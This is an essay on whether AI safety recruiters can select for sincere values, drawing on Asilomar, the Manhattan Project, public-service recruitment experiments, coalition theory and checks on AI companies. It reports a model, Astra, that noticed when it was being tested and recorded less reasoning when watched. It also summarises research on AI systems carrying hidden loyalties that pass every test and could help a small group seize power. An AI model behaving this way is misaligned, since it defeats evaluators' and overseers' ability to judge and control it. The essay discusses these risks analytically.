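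Biologists have more than once paused research that might be dangerous. In 1974 Paul Berg and others asked scientists to postpone some of the first experiments in combining DNA from different organisms. Nobody had been harmed, and Berg admitted that the delay would deprive the field of worthwhile research. *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (Sundaram, 2023) recounts that, as far as anyone knows, every laboratory complied. The following year a conference at Asilomar, in California, agreed on safety rules that became the basis of American regulation. In 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues voluntarily paused their bird flu experiments. A White House fact sheet, quoted in AllSides' *Trump keeps promise by signing EO banning federal funding for gain-of-function research* (2025), therefore went too far when it claimed that researchers "have not acknowledged" the harm their work could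 do.

Sundaram also asks whether the scientists at Asilomar were trying to head off stricter rules from outside. About 150 molecular biologists and only one bioethicist attended, and the agenda left out biological warfare. Even if the scientists' motives were mixed, they gave up some research before anyone forced them to. The pause was short and nearly everyone in the small field observed it, which helped because no laboratory fell far behind a rival.

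### The Manhattan Project

Many of the physicists who built the atomic bomb joined the Manhattan Project because they feared Germany might get the bomb first. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, found the idea of making such a weapon "abhorrent", as he wrote in *Leaving the bomb project* (1985). But he persuaded himself that the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one, and he never intended them to drop it.

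In March 1944 Joseph Rotblat was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, then America's allies. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat*, he explains that he had also come to think the war in Europe would end before the bomb was ready, but he stayed because the Germans might still find a shortcut. When he learned late in 1944 that they had abandoned their bomb project, he asked to leave, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb.

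Rotblat later asked others why they had stayed. Most often they said they were curious whether the bomb would work, and thought the debate about using it could wait until after the test. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan quickly. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but were afraid that leaving would damage their careers. Rotblat thought that all these scientists were a minority with a conscience, and that most of their colleagues were content to let someone else decide. He may have been unfair to people he didn't know well, but Robert Serber, who stayed, did turn down a passage of moral justification that his co-author had drafted for his memoirs, according to Times Higher Education's *Pure science, no apologies*.

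Of the reasons Rotblat heard, only fear for one's career looks much like putting personal advantage ahead of safety. Saving soldiers' lives was a moral reason that many people would still accept. The army also made it harder for anyone to follow Rotblat's example. Security officers had a file of spying allegations against him. They conceded that the allegations were worthless but forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so he said he was worried about his wife in Poland.

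Leo Szilard helped start the American effort to build an atomic bomb in 1939 by getting Albert Einstein to warn President Roosevelt that Germany might build one. In July 1945, after Germany's defeat, he and about 70 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition against using the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first refused public terms of surrender. Szilard asked Edward Teller, who was at Los Alamos, to help. Teller declined, writing that scientists were not entitled to a say in the bomb's use just because they happened to have made it.

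Teller later became one of the most influential scientists in America. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, he campaigned for the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and in 1952 he helped to found a second weapons laboratory. In 1954 he testified at the hearing that ended Robert Oppenheimer's access to nuclear secrets, and said he would feel safer with public matters in other hands. He opposed the 1963 treaty that limited nuclear tests and promoted missile defence in the 1980s. Teller always said that the free world had to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. His fear of communism was sincere, as far as anyone can tell, but acting on it also brought him his influence.

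Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos, agreed with the other scientists on the project that Hitler must not win. But he passed the bomb's secrets to the Soviet Union because he didn't think the West should be the only side to have it.

In 1943, all four of these men would have told a recruiter that Germany might build the bomb first. They disagreed about who else should have it and when it would be acceptable to use it, but they hardly needed to discuss this while Germany was the enemy. An alliance that rests on one belief about a rival can last only as long as that belief, and it reveals little about what its members will do afterwards. The belief is also easy to replace. Teller kept working on nuclear weapons as his fear shifted from Germany to the Soviet Union.

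For a short time the project also seemed to carry a risk of extinction. In 1942 Teller wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and Hans Bethe soon calculated that it could not. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the work if the chance had been more than about three in a million. With 2.3 billion people alive, a risk at that limit meant about 7,000 expected deaths. Tom's invented company adds two percentage points of risk, more than 6,000 times Compton's limit. However, Compton was speaking long after the bomb had worked. The physicists who checked the danger were right, but they wanted to build the bomb, so they had the same conflict of interest as the virologists.

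### What the winner would get

Tom starts his company to gain control. A biologist who made a pandemic weapon would gain very little control, because the disease would keep spreading whether or not its maker wanted it to. Some governments have wanted biological weapons anyway. The Soviet Union secretly kept a large programme after signing the treaty that bans them. But that programme added to the arsenal of a state that already had an army and nuclear weapons. No scientist could have used such a weapon to run a country. Ordinary work on pandemics offers grants, prestige and sometimes a valuable contract. Bankman-Fried's pandemic spending may have won him friends in Congress, but it didn't make a pandemic more likely.

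The physicists who built the first nuclear weapons couldn't keep the power those weapons brought, because the army owned the bombs and President Truman decided how to use them. An AI company, by contrast, owns what it builds, and can sell it or use it to build something better.

| What someone builds | What there is to gain | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic weapon | A threat that its maker can't control | At most a government |
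| Vaccines and research on dangerous pathogens | Grants, reputation and contracts | Scientists, universities and drug companies |
| An atomic bomb | The power to threaten or deter other countries | Governments |
| AGI | Great wealth and perhaps command over other people | The company that builds it, unless a government steps in |

OpenAI's reported value of $852 billion is nearly a thousand times that of the cancelled vaccine contract, although a company's value and a single contract aren't strictly comparable. The commenter may therefore have failed to think of a case in biology more because the prize is smaller there than because of biologists' values. Someone who would give up a safety rule for control of AGI might work on vaccines for 30 years without facing a similar choice.

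Nobody has yet built AGI, and a government could take charge of it as the United States took charge of the atomic bomb. Founders would then have less to gain by racing to build it. But the power would pass to officials and generals, most of whom were never screened for concern about extinction.

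## Can recruiters select for values, and what does it cost?

Field-builders decide how to advertise their own jobs and whom to hire, though they have no say in who becomes a general. The best evidence on how these choices affect recruits' motives comes from public services, where economists have varied the job offers or measured how honest and public-spirited the applicants were.

### A career or a chance to serve

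In 2010 Zambia's government created a new post, the community health assistant, and wanted two for each of 167 rural communities. Officials worried that a civil service career would attract people who cared more about promotion than about their neighbours. Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues tested this in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (2020) by randomly dividing 48 districts into two equal groups. Recruitment posters in one group read, "Want to serve your community?" Those in the other used the phrase "boost your career" and listed more senior jobs, such as nurse, that could follow. The job itself was the same. All the recruits trained together for a year and heard the same facts about promotion, so later differences in their work should reflect who had chosen to apply.

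The career poster attracted people with better school exam results, averaging 24.8 points against 23.3 for the service group. Ashraf and colleagues also measured prosociality, or concern for other people's welfare, by asking the 1,585 interviewees whether they expected to stay in the community and how far they felt its interests were their own. The career group averaged 2.34 and the service group 2.51, a gap that could easily be due to chance. There was no gap among the people the selection panels chose.

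In the end, 307 people started work. Over 18 months, the service group averaged 319 household visits each, and those who had answered the career poster averaged 94 more, or 29%. Young children in the career group's areas were also about a quarter less likely to be underweight, though that estimate is less certain.

Ashraf and colleagues explain the result by what applicants could earn elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the job is worth 60 to anyone who takes it, apart from the satisfaction of helping. A woman who could earn 50 elsewhere will apply even if she doesn't care about her neighbours, but one who could earn 100 will apply only if helping them is worth at least 40 to her. The most able applicants therefore tend to be the most committed. If better prospects raise the job's value to 80, a woman who could earn 120 may apply too, but again only if helping is worth at least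 40 to her.

Better career prospects also attract less able people who care less, but panels that hire on ability turn them down. In Zambia, ranking in the top three in a community for exam results raised an applicant's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points. Ranking in the top three for prosociality raised it by only 3 to 7 points, so the panels got committed staff mostly by selecting for ability.

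### When the promise of money puts people off

Deserranno (2019), in *Financial Incentives as Signals*, found the opposite in Uganda. BRAC, a large development charity, was recruiting village women to give health advice, check on pregnant women and new mothers, and sell goods such as soap and salt. The women earned no salary but kept a margin on their sales. Because earnings varied widely, BRAC could truthfully advertise the highest monthly figure (200,000 shillings, or about $59), a middling one (30,000) or the lowest (7,000). Deserranno randomly assigned one of these figures to each of 315 communities. According to J-PAL's *Advertising Higher Earnings during Recruitment Processes for Community Service Providers in Uganda*, 4,863 women saw the recruitment leaflets.

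The highest figure attracted about three applicants for each vacancy, compared with two for the lowest. But Deserranno (2015) reports in *Essays in Development Economics*, her doctoral thesis, that women who had volunteered in health care before were 36% less likely to apply when they saw the highest figure. Women who had never volunteered were three times as likely to apply when they saw it. Deserranno also gave the 301 women BRAC hired a chance to donate privately to a health charity, and those who had seen the highest figure gave 55% less than those who had seen the lowest.

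After two years, the women who had seen the highest figure were also 14 percentage points more likely to have quit. Some probably left because they earned less than they expected, which has little to do with their values. But the difference shrank by 40% once Deserranno allowed for prosociality, so values seem to explain part of it. The women who had seen the lowest figure also carried out more checks on mothers, according to J-PAL.

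To find out why, Deserranno showed the same leaflets to about 6,800 other people and asked what they thought of the job. Of those shown the highest pay figure, 47% saw the job mainly as a way to make money, compared with 40% of those shown the lowest. Nobody in these villages had met a BRAC health worker before, so the pay was one of the few clues to what the work was like. BRAC has since changed its recruiting to stress that the role is voluntary and to play down the money.

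Recruiters in Zambia promised a career in health care, which is a way of helping people, while BRAC's leaflet made the job look more like running a shop. Differences in ability may matter too. The Ugandan women had similar education and income whatever figure they saw, so the prospect of more money didn't attract abler people to replace the volunteers it lost.

### Where dishonest people want to work

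In Mexico, higher pay attracted better applicants without any sign of this loss. In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2012) studied a federal programme hiring development workers for poor areas. It offered 5,000 pesos a month in some places and 3,750 in others, chosen at random. The sample was 1,920 people in 106 localities, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. The higher wage attracted applicants with higher IQs, and the study found no evidence that they were less motivated. It estimated that raising the wage by 10% would increase the supply of workers by about 20%.

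Two further studies measured honesty. In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (2017), Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked more than 600 students in Bangalore to roll a die 42 times in private and report the results, and paid them more for higher numbers. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but those with very high totals had probably cheated. Students with above-average totals were about six percentage points more likely to want a government job, and hiring the ablest applicants would not have made the intake more honest. Hanna and Wang also tested government nurses, and those who reported high totals were more likely to skip work dishonestly.

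In *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (2019), Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar game with students at the University of Copenhagen. Honest students tended to want public jobs, while dishonest ones preferred better-paid private work. Barfort and colleagues concluded that raising public pay in Denmark would attract more dishonest people.

Much of the difference between the five results can be explained by what each job offered someone who mainly wanted to get ahead.

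| Job | What it offered a self-interested person | Who wanted it |
|---|---|---|
| Health assistant, Zambia | A career, though talent earned more elsewhere | Abler people, and the ablest were also committed |
| Health promoter, Uganda | Income from sales, which one leaflet made look large | More people, but fewer past volunteers |
| Development worker, Mexico | A higher wage | Abler people who were no less motivated |
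| Government official, India | A secure job and perhaps bribes | Students who cheated |
| Government official, Denmark | Less than a private employer would pay | Honest students |

Ashraf and colleagues say the most important condition for their result in Zambia is that able people can earn more outside the job than in it. Otherwise, every able person would apply, however little they cared about others. A good engineer who joins a small AI safety charity usually gives up a higher salary at a technology company, so the same reasoning may well apply to her. It probably doesn't apply to someone joining a leading AI company, which pays for talent about as well as any employer.

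OpenAI raised its early salaries to compete with DeepMind, but high pay also makes a job attractive to people with no interest in its mission. In this respect a leading AI company is like a Danish ministry that pays more than private firms do. Deserranno's results suggest that high pay has the most effect on who applies when an employer is new, as OpenAI was then, because applicants to a well-known company can learn about the work in other ways.

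Paying less would discourage some people who only want money. But it would also exclude good candidates with children or debts, and it wouldn't deter someone who wants influence and already has enough to live on.

None of the five studies concerns existential risk or company founders. In the Zambian study, prosociality meant attachment to one's own community, which a person can feel strongly without caring much about strangers. The Zambian health assistants also had little power to misuse. By 2019 only five of the 307 had applied to train for a higher post, so we can learn little from them about what ambitious recruits do once they are in charge.

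### Telling who means it

In 2005, claiming to worry that AI would kill everyone mostly drew puzzled looks. The same claim can now help someone get a job or a grant, so a recruiter learns less from it. Even people who already have a job may say what they think others want to hear. Ashraf and colleagues gave each new health assistant 50 beans to divide among the benefits of the job. Both groups put the most beans on serving the community, but the researchers suspected that the job's title had led people to exaggerate.

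People reveal more by what they do when they think nobody is checking than by what they say. Hanna and Wang found that the die game predicted who wanted a government job, whereas questions about corruption did not do so reliably. Deserranno could learn from the women's donations because the women gave in private, after BRAC had hired them. But if recruiters selected people by their die rolls or donations, applicants would soon learn to report average numbers and give generously.

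An imperfect test of values can still help recruiters. Suppose 100 people apply to an AI safety organisation, of whom 80 are sincere and 20 will say whatever gets them hired. If an interview about values passes 90% of the sincere applicants and 30% of the insincere ones, 72 sincere and 6 insincere people pass. The insincere share falls from 20% of applicants to about 8% of those who pass, but the organisation turns away eight sincere people. These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them.

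| What changes | Insincere share of applicants | Insincere applicants who pass | Insincere share of those who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 30% | 8% |
| Applicants learn the right answers | 20% | 80% | 18% |
| High pay attracts more opportunists | 50% | 30% | 25% |
| Both | 50% | 80% | 47% |

As the field becomes richer and better known, it will probably move down this table. A second interview would cut the 8% to about 3% if it caught different people from the first, but somebody who faked one interview well can probably fake another.

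Even 8% may be too high if insincere recruits are more likely to become leaders. Suppose one of the 78 will eventually run the organisation, and each insincere recruit is five times as likely as a sincere one to get the post, because he wants it more and has fewer scruples about how he gets it. The organisation then has a 29% chance of ending up with an insincere leader. In a research team, colleagues can check a bad recruit's results or take over his work. But if he becomes head of an AI company and adds two percentage points of extinction risk, as Tom's company would, nobody else's good work is likely to make up for it. A 29% chance of that amounts to about 47 million expected deaths among people alive today.

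An organisation could ask about values again before each promotion. But founders appoint themselves, so no recruiter interviews them. Investors and the first few employees come closest to interviewing them, and they may care more about whether the company will succeed than about the founders' values.

Sincere recruits can also change. The Zambian health assistants who had answered the service poster at first put 44% of their beans on serving the community and 12% on a good career. Nearly two years later, when they knew about their chances of promotion, they put 37% on service and 15% on a career. The beans measured what they saw in the job, which isn't quite the same as their values. Still, people who came to serve had started to notice what else the job offered, and a researcher whose shares in an AI company are suddenly worth millions has much more to gain personally than they did.

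Supervising people may therefore be more useful than choosing them carefully. *Effects of economic and social incentives on bureaucratic quality*, a presentation on health services in Sierra Leone, reports that financial incentives and community monitoring made a difference, while recruitment made little.

### What happens when everyone agrees

Even if a recruiter could overcome these difficulties and hire only people who shared her values, her recruits might agree with each other too much. Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher on existential risk, argued in 2020 that effective altruists already did. In *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists*, she wrote that members called people "value-aligned" if they shared the movement's methods, priorities and habits as well as its moral views. She thought this made the movement homogeneous and encouraged members to defer to a few admired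 people, so that everyone could make the same mistake without noticing.

To illustrate her worry, suppose five people review a plan and each has an even chance of missing its main flaw. All five will miss it about 3% of the time if they think independently, but half the time if they think exactly alike. If they think alike, their agreement will also make them more confident in the plan.

Shared values can also make people less likely to scrutinize one another. Members of the movement had less reason to look closely at Bankman-Fried's business while they believed he shared their values.

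A defender of shared values could reply that people who want the same things exchange information and correct each other more easily. Effective altruists also disagree more than Cremer's description suggests. Nanda and Barnett, for example, disagreed about slowing AI down. But people who disagree about AI may still have gone to the same universities and trust the same authorities.

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, extended the criticism to the study of existential risk. They argued that the field's most influential texts rest on a "techno-utopian approach" that combines total utilitarianism, a strong form of longtermism, and transhumanism, the view that becoming something more than human would be valuable. Under Bostrom's early definition, they point out, it would be an existential catastrophe if people lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological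 progress. Few people would put that in the same category as extinction.

Cremer and Kemp think hardly anyone outside the field holds all three views. In one survey, under a quarter of philosophers accepted any form of consequentialism, let alone total utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of a transhumanist association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men. The field's main research centres were in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of their money came from a few billionaires. Anyone seeking a grant would have good reason to adopt the donors' outlook, or appear to.

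Cremer and Kemp also think these values affect the advice the field gives. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord rates AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century but recommends research on safe AGI over delaying or stopping its development. Cremer and Kemp note that researchers on existential risk are often more willing to ban dangerous biology. They suggest this may be because the techno-utopian future needs advanced AI but not engineered viruses.

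That explanation is doubtful. The total view, which is part of the approach they criticise, can favour very long delays, and some effective altruists have since called for a pause. Ord may have thought in 2020 that governments would not agree to stop.

The field's defenders can also point out that an unusual moral view may be correct. Cremer and Kemp accept this, but they think it is risky to rely on one such view when philosophers are so uncertain about morality. They also anticipate the reply that scholars only explore ideas and don't make decisions. They answer that by 2021 a UN Secretary-General's report had mentioned existential risks and Britain's prime minister had referred to Ord.

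They accept that most people would want to avoid extinction and recommend studying its causes separately from the question of which futures are best. For recruitment, this leads to a position like Nanda's, with the added benefit that people with different visions of the future could check each other's assumptions.

Most of this criticism concerns agreement about outcomes. A laboratory loses little if all its staff refuse to lie about safety tests. A recruiter could therefore look for honesty and respect for limits on power while welcoming disagreement about population ethics. This may be hard in practice, because people tend to trust those who talk and think as they do. An interviewer who believes she is judging a candidate's honesty may be responding to the books they have both read.

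### A wide pitch or a narrow one

A narrow pitch also loses talent, as Zabel suspected the philosophical pitch was doing. In the Zambia experiment, for example, Ashraf and colleagues calculated that the 147 health assistants from the service districts would have made 13,818 more household visits if they had been as productive as those from the career districts. The career recruits were just as prosocial, so the officials who preferred the service message for fear of attracting selfish people would have given up those visits without gaining more prosocial recruits.

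AI safety organisations may not be so lucky. Suppose a pitch based on moral philosophy attracts 200 suitable applicants, 5% of them insincere, while a pitch based on the danger attracts 500, 20% of them insincere. After the same interview as before, the moral pitch yields 171 sincere people and 3 insincere ones, while the danger pitch yields 360 and 30. Choosing the danger pitch adds 189 sincere people and 27 insincere ones, or seven sincere people for each insincere one.

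If these recruits will do research that others check, gaining seven good ones is probably worth accepting one bad one. An organisation choosing someone to control its money or decide when to release a model needs only one person, so it can turn away many good candidates to avoid a bad one.

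## What can keep allies in line without shared morality?

Even a careful recruiter will hire some people who don't share her values, and the values of others will change once they have money or power. Allies might still agree on what to do and on rules for doing it, and let someone else enforce those rules. Philosophers and lawyers worked on this problem long before AI because, in every country, people with incompatible moralities have to live under the same laws.

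### Agreeing for different reasons

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls asked how a society could be both just and stable when its citizens' religions and philosophies contradict each other. His answer was an overlapping consensus, in which everyone accepts the same basic principles of justice, each for their own moral reasons. A Catholic might support religious freedom because she thinks faith must be voluntary, and an atheist because he thinks the state shouldn't judge beliefs.

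Rawls contrasted this with a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only because it isn't strong enough to win. He thought sixteenth-century Catholics and Protestants had only such a truce. Both believed a ruler should uphold the true religion, so either would have stopped tolerating the other once it was dominant. The same concern applies to an AI company that promises to share control of AGI, because it may make the promise while level with its rivals and have to keep it when far ahead.

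The legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed in his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* that judges often agree on how to decide a case without agreeing on a general theory of law. Likewise, people can support protecting an endangered species even if some value it for its own sake and others hope to get medicines from it.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applied Sunstein's idea that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it to the field of AI policy. Some scholars in that field worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and others about later dangers, including extinction. Stix and Maas thought both groups could support limits on military AI or measures against AI-generated disinformation. They recommended such agreements where action is urgent and the deeper dispute won't end soon. As a precedent, they cited the scientists who opposed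 missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, who agreed closely on concrete policies and kept in touch with Soviet colleagues. The scientists' work prepared the way for the 1972 arms control treaty.

Stix and Maas also described how such agreements fail. Allies who never discuss their reasons don't know where their agreement ends, so it may break down suddenly. They may also settle on a policy too early, when more discussion would have led to a better one. The worst case is an agreement on something as vague as "responsible AI development", which discourages debate without committing anyone to act.

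### What holds a coalition together

The political scientist Paul Sabatier studied coalitions that last a decade or more. Starting in 1988, he developed a theory that divides their members' beliefs into three layers. The deep core is basic values, such as how much freedom matters compared with equality. The policy core covers a whole area of policy, including how serious the problem is, what causes it, and whether governments or markets should have authority over it. Secondary beliefs concern details such as budgets. Sabatier thought that shared policy core beliefs hold a coalition together, and that members will give up secondary beliefs before policy core ones.

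Nanda's pitch covers only the part of the policy core about how serious the danger is. The policy core also includes who should have authority over AI, which is nearly the same question as who may hold power. If Sabatier is right, a longtermist and a Catholic who both want governments to control AGI will be steadier allies than two longtermists who disagree about that.

*Bootleggers and Baptists*, a 1983 article by the economist Bruce Yandle, describes a coalition with even less in common. Baptists in the American South wanted the law to close liquor shops on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, wanted the same law because it shut their competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass it. The bootleggers would support the law only as long as they profited from it, and they would not have wanted the police to enforce it against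 bootlegging.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, has made this kind of charge against Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. On 30 November 2026 Amodei asked Congress for compulsory risk assessments and audits. According to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, Sacks called this "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford the fixed costs and small ones can't. But Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or releases, including Anthropic's. A company that supported regulation only for profit would be unlikely to ask for that unless it was sure its own models would pass. Yandle's argument also doesn't show that a law is bad whenever some of its supporters profit from it.

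None of these theories was about a race to build AGI, but each suggests what might happen to an alliance when conditions change.

| What the allies have | If the danger seems to recede | If the prize grows |
|---|---|---|
| An overlapping consensus | They keep the rules, because each has moral reasons to | They keep the rules even if one of them becomes dominant |
| An incompletely theorised agreement | They may discover that they wanted the rules for different dangers | It may break down at a point nobody had discussed |
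| Shared policy core beliefs | It lasts among people who would still distrust uncontrolled companies | It lasts if they agree on who should control AI, but not if they agree only on the danger |
| Baptists and bootleggers | The Baptists lose interest, and the bootleggers stay if the rules still pay | The bootleggers leave, or press for weaker rules |

### Three coalitions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was both broad scientific consensus that people could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry. They would probably agree on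 little about what makes a good future, but they agreed on a concrete request, so this is close to a pure case of Sunstein's idea. However, most of them had no prospect of building superintelligence, so they gave up little by signing.

By December 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a bill with a similar aim, which Congress has not passed. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) describes the bill as a permanent ban, whereas the statement included conditions for ending one. Someone who hopes superintelligence will eventually be safe could therefore sign the statement but oppose the bill. Stix and Maas warned about this kind of hidden boundary. Amodei also thinks superintelligence is dangerous, but he opposes a ban and calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

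The second coalition has much more to lose. On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published an open letter (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories asked only for the means to slow down if necessary, though headlines called this a demand for a slowdown. The limited request made it easier for people with different views to sign. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted to establish that many people saw a possible need to coordinate, and hoped companies would start designing the tools themselves. Laura Weidinger was worried about a race without any assurance that AI would serve the public.

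The letter did not commit its signatories to stop work. By December the US government had created no such tools, though the heads of several companies had moved closer to the signatories' position. On the day Amodei published his proposals, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed a British call for a global agreement. Anthropic had also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. The letter's contribution to these changes is hard to judge, because a series of security failures was pushing the companies in the same direction.

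*Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) explains that agreement among the companies has achieved so little because, as in the race models, none of them wants to slow down first. OpenAI has written this into its policy, which since 2025 has allowed it to relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. Even if the companies agreed about the danger and the right response, they could still carry on until someone can hold them all to an agreement.

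The third coalition is the six companies that signed a White House accord on 29 September. The accord doesn't bind them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a one-page document with four layers of protection. Companies will monitor their models, form a team to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a committee of independent directors review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, and that some commentators doubt whether the controls are clear or strict enough.

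The main result so far is a timetable. On 3 December, the companies agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by the end of the year and minimum standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Their board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date.

Yandle might have suspected the companies of accepting a weak agreement to avoid a strict law. That is harder to believe of Anthropic and OpenAI, which have since asked for compulsory limits, but it may still be true of others among the six. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the agreement but argued that the public would be in danger if even one company broke its promises.

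### Who can stop whom

A check that works regardless of people's motives has to give someone the power to stop someone else. Most existing checks do this only weakly.

| Check | Who can stop whom | How it has fared |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit control | A charity's directors can dismiss a company's chief executive | OpenAI's board did so in 2023, but he was back within five days |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The trustees can replace directors, who can dismiss the chief executive | The trustees have appointed directors but have not publicly overruled the company |
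| Evaluators inside companies | They can warn, but not stop anyone | OpenAI released a model that its testers couldn't vouch for |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can alert officials, who may be able to act | California's law took effect only in January 2026 |
| Audit laws | A regulator could fine a company or block a model, depending on the law | California's governor vetoed one in 2024 |

In September 2023, Anthropic announced a trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. They hold special shares that let them elect some of its directors, with a plan for that number to grow to a majority. But a large enough majority of the other shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's policy on dangerous models has also required its directors to consult the trust about changes. The trustees therefore presumably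 had a chance to object before the company dropped its promise to pause, but they didn't publicly say that they objected.

In late 2026, investors expected Anthropic to sell shares to the public. New shareholders may care less about its mission than the early ones did, although a large majority may also be harder to assemble among so many owners. The trustees could face the same problem as OpenAI's board, because firing a chief executive achieves little if the staff would rather follow him.

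Amodei wants the law to require evaluators with "employee-like access" to AI companies, who could see problems that a company would prefer to keep quiet. InfoCom reports that Anthropic already works with some such evaluators. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave, which gives them a reason not to offend it. Evaluators may also be unable to reach a conclusion. Rodriguez describes tests of OpenAI's model Astra, which detected about half the time that someone was testing it. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it. Amodei would let the government block unsafe models, which would give evaluators' findings more force.

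Employees often know about a danger first, but their employer can make it expensive to speak. In 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, expecting to lose most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he had not known about the threat to people's shares and was embarrassed by it, and the company released former employees from the promise. California has since made it illegal for developers of the most advanced AI to punish safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger, though the law still depends on staff being willing to report one.

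California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and follow them, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Such a fine would do little to deter a company that expected to earn $100 million by releasing a model early, though the publicity might.

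Who chooses the auditor also matters. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this in 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors falsely reported that the factories were within the legal limits. The researchers assigned auditors to some of the factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and those factories then polluted less, although nobody had tried to find more honest auditors or owners. Under the White House accord, each company will hire its own auditor, as the factories used to.

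### Keeping a small group from taking control

Some checks are meant to stop anyone from gaining enough power to ignore the others. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that people who seize power have always needed help from many others, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, Soviet special forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. Advanced AI might do the work of soldiers and officials, and might never refuse an order.

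They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could secretly build loyalty to himself into systems that others use, such as military robots, and those systems could still pass every test. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and break into computers better than any opponent.

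Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to make rules against such uses, build those rules into their systems, let auditors search the systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable ones with several other parties. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, supervise the companies more closely, and buy the AI for critical work from several independent suppliers. A would-be dictator would then face opponents with similar tools. But each additional party with access to a dangerous system could misuse it or let thieves copy it.

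People at rival companies now share part of this fear. In October 2026 Hinton, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark were among the researchers who warned that one company or country could turn a small lead in AI into a decisive advantage, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Pachocki and Clark signed in a personal capacity. The group proposed auditors inside the companies and compulsory reports on how much of their AI research was automated.

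Sharing power also reduces what an ambitious person can gain. After the lecture on AI risk, Tom valued control of AGI at 20% as much as survival, well above the 8% at which starting a company becomes worthwhile. If rules required the winner to share so much that he kept less than two fifths of the control he would have had alone, Tom would not start a company, even though he cared no more about other people than before.

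Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that spreading power also lets people with different moralities make deals. In its example, most people in the far future want a pleasant world of a familiar kind and a few are total utilitarians. If the first group took our galaxy and the second took all the others within reach, both would get nearly everything they wanted. Someone who already controlled everything would have little reason to bargain, and a very small ruling group is less likely to include anyone with the right values. But bargaining is also dangerous, because people can extract concessions by threatening to do what others find most terrible.

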